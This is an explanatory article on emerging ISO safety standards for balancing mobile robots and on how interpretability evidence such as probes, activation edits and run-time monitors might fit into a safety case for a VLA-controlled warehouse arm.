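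MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal* describes a gap in existing safety standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots that balance through active control, whether on legs or wheels. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, so its requirements can still change. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026.

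ISO also had a separate standard for other industrial mobile robots at the earlier working-draft stage. Both projects concern industrial workplaces, and the one for stable mobile robots explicitly assumes that the public cannot enter freely. A company that wants to sell a humanoid for private homes will get little direct help from either.

### A worked argument for a warehouse arm

A company might use a VLA to control an arm that packs boxes in a cell that people sometimes enter. The company wants to claim that the arm never moves towards a person who is close enough for it to hit. The easiest version to check is the stricter claim that the arm stands still whenever anyone is within a set distance.

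A simplified form of the usual calculation for that distance is

$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+C$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed of an approaching person, $t_r$ the time the safety system needs to react, $t_s$ the time the arm needs to stop, $v_r$ the arm's speed, $d_s$ its braking distance and $C$ a margin for measurement errors. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, an arm speed of 1 metre a second, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres. If the arm is limited to 0.25 metres a second and can stop in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.56 metres.

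No term in the formula depends on how the policy works. A laser scanner and a separate safety controller can enforce the distance whatever the policy commands. Safety controllers in industrial robots commonly must have less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. The 3,000 clean trials, at one minute each, total 50 hours and put an upper bound of 0.06 an hour on the policy's failure rate, which is 60,000 times higher. To show by testing alone that the policy meets the controller's limit, the company would need three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years with one arm.

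The one-in-a-million figure covers only hardware failures. It doesn't cover a person hidden from the scanner behind a pallet, or a long pole in the gripper that extends the arm's reach beyond the protected distance, so the company needs separate evidence on both. The safety function must also be independent of the policy in practice. If the scanner's software used the policy's camera, a dirty lens could disable both.

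The company may also want to claim that the policy itself avoids people, because frequent emergency stops slow the work and every stop relies on the safety function. Internal evidence supports this part of the case:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stands still when anyone is within 1.09 metres | Scanner tests, measured stopping times, reliability of the controller | A hidden person, a long load, a shared fault |
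| The policy has information about where people are | A probe for each person's position, tested on new layouts and clothing | The probe reads vests or usual standing places; the policy ignores the information |
| The policy uses that information to plan its path | An intervention that changes the represented position, in complete rollouts | Random edits have the same effect; another signal takes over in untested scenes |
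| The arm slows down when conditions become unfamiliar | A run-time monitor calibrated on the warehouse's own successful runs | A late alarm, a changed camera, or so many false alarms that staff switch it off |

Engineers record people standing, kneeling and reaching into the cell, with and without vests, and fit a linear probe for their positions. Even with the usual controls, a good score wouldn't show that the policy uses this information. A poor score for kneeling people would be more useful. It would give the engineers a reason to test kneeling poses first, even though the probe might just be too simple.

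While a person stands to the left of the arm, the engineers edit the policy's activations to represent the person as being on the right. If the policy uses this information, it should leave more room on the right. The test belongs in a simulator or an empty cell because it deliberately makes the policy misjudge where the person is. Suppose the path changes as expected in 180 of 200 rollouts, compared with 10 of 200 for random edits of the same size. That would be good evidence that the policy uses the represented position in those scenes. The 20 exceptions are worth inspecting because the policy may have a second way to detect people, as the edited CoinRun agent did with buzzsaws.

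The monitor can't replace the scanner because it detects failures too slowly. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.09 metres in about 0.7 seconds. OpenVLA completes about four steps in that time, but MIND typically needed at least ten to detect a failure. The monitor can still slow the arm when performance deteriorates over minutes, for example because someone has knocked the camera out of position.

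If one of the last three claims fails, the arm may stop too often or take awkward paths, but the scanner still protects people. If the company instead relied on the policy to avoid people, any of the same defeaters could lead to an injury. The probe or intervention would then need much stronger support than current methods can provide.

### The case for looking inside

A policy can pass a behavioural test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure, as when the vehicle stopped for a cyclist whom CW-Net's planner had hardly registered. Similarly, an assessor who relied on standard LIBERO scores could wrongly conclude that a policy would find an object that had moved.

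An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful in a safety case. One well-tested finding that the arm responds to vests is enough to defeat the claim that it responds to people, even if no one understands the rest of the network. The engineer can confirm the finding with a simple behavioural test, so the case doesn't depend on trusting the interpretability method.

Containment also has limits. Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoid robots making beds and handing residents cups of coffee in a care home. A speed limit doesn't stop a robot from giving someone the wrong pills, and a scanner that stopped it near people would prevent it from doing its job. Independent safety functions work best for hazards that engineers can define by position, speed or force. When a hazard depends on what an object is or what a person needs, the safety case has to rely more on the learned policy, so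 evidence about how the policy decides becomes more valuable.

### Why it can't certify the absence of a fault

A safety case often needs a negative claim, such as "no background object can make the arm speed up". To support this with internal evidence, an engineer would have to show that the analysis covers everything in the network that affects speed. No current method comes close to covering that much. MIND, for example, could name fewer than 0.4 per cent of OpenVLA's dictionary features. A harmful dependence could be in the unnamed features, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

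The results can also change even if the robot does not. A second dictionary, trained from a different random start, may lack many of the first one's features, and common quality measures often rank the two differently. If a feature disappears when another laboratory repeats the analysis, an assessor has no good reason to rely on a certificate that depends on it. MIND's named features were more stable, but a safety argument would still need to account for those that changed.

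*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a common framework for judging such explanations. The University of Oxford summarises its five criteria: how accurately an explanation identifies the process behind a behaviour, how completely it does so, whether the findings are consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Evidence about the vest could be accurate and verifiable but far from complete. It would then be enough to reject a claim about the arm, but not to certify that the arm has no other shortcut. The survey's team also emphasises that understanding a model does not by itself solve AI safety.

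The two positions are therefore compatible for the warehouse arm. Internal evidence can uncover a weak argument and guide further tests, while the scanner, the speed limit and the safety controller protect people from faults that nobody finds. The order of protective measures in the Machinery Regulation supports this division. The regulation also requires moving parts to stop if a component of a protective device fails, and compliance would be hard to demonstrate for a monitor that reads neural activations.

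The disagreement is over how much internal evidence should count when a robot lacks an adequate independent safeguard. Poor alternatives don't make that evidence more reliable, though one could argue that it should count for more because it is the best available. A company in that position should restrict the robot's tasks, its speed or the people it may approach until the company can support the remaining claims.

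### No known precedent

No published safety case or regulator's decision is widely known to have relied on a probe, a feature dictionary or an activation intervention in a robot or vehicle. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely publish complete safety cases and authorities often review them in confidence. The closest examples are the reported uses of CW-Net, in which people used the concepts to diagnose and predict a test car's behaviour, but not as grounds for approving it.

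Internal evidence may be easier to use first in accident investigations than in approvals. Investigators have one event to explain and wouldn't have to prove that the rest of the network is free of faults. They can replay the recorded images through the same weights, edit the suspected cue and see whether the planned movement changes. They can then compare the result with the physical evidence and new trials. A mistaken explanation could still lead to the wrong repair.
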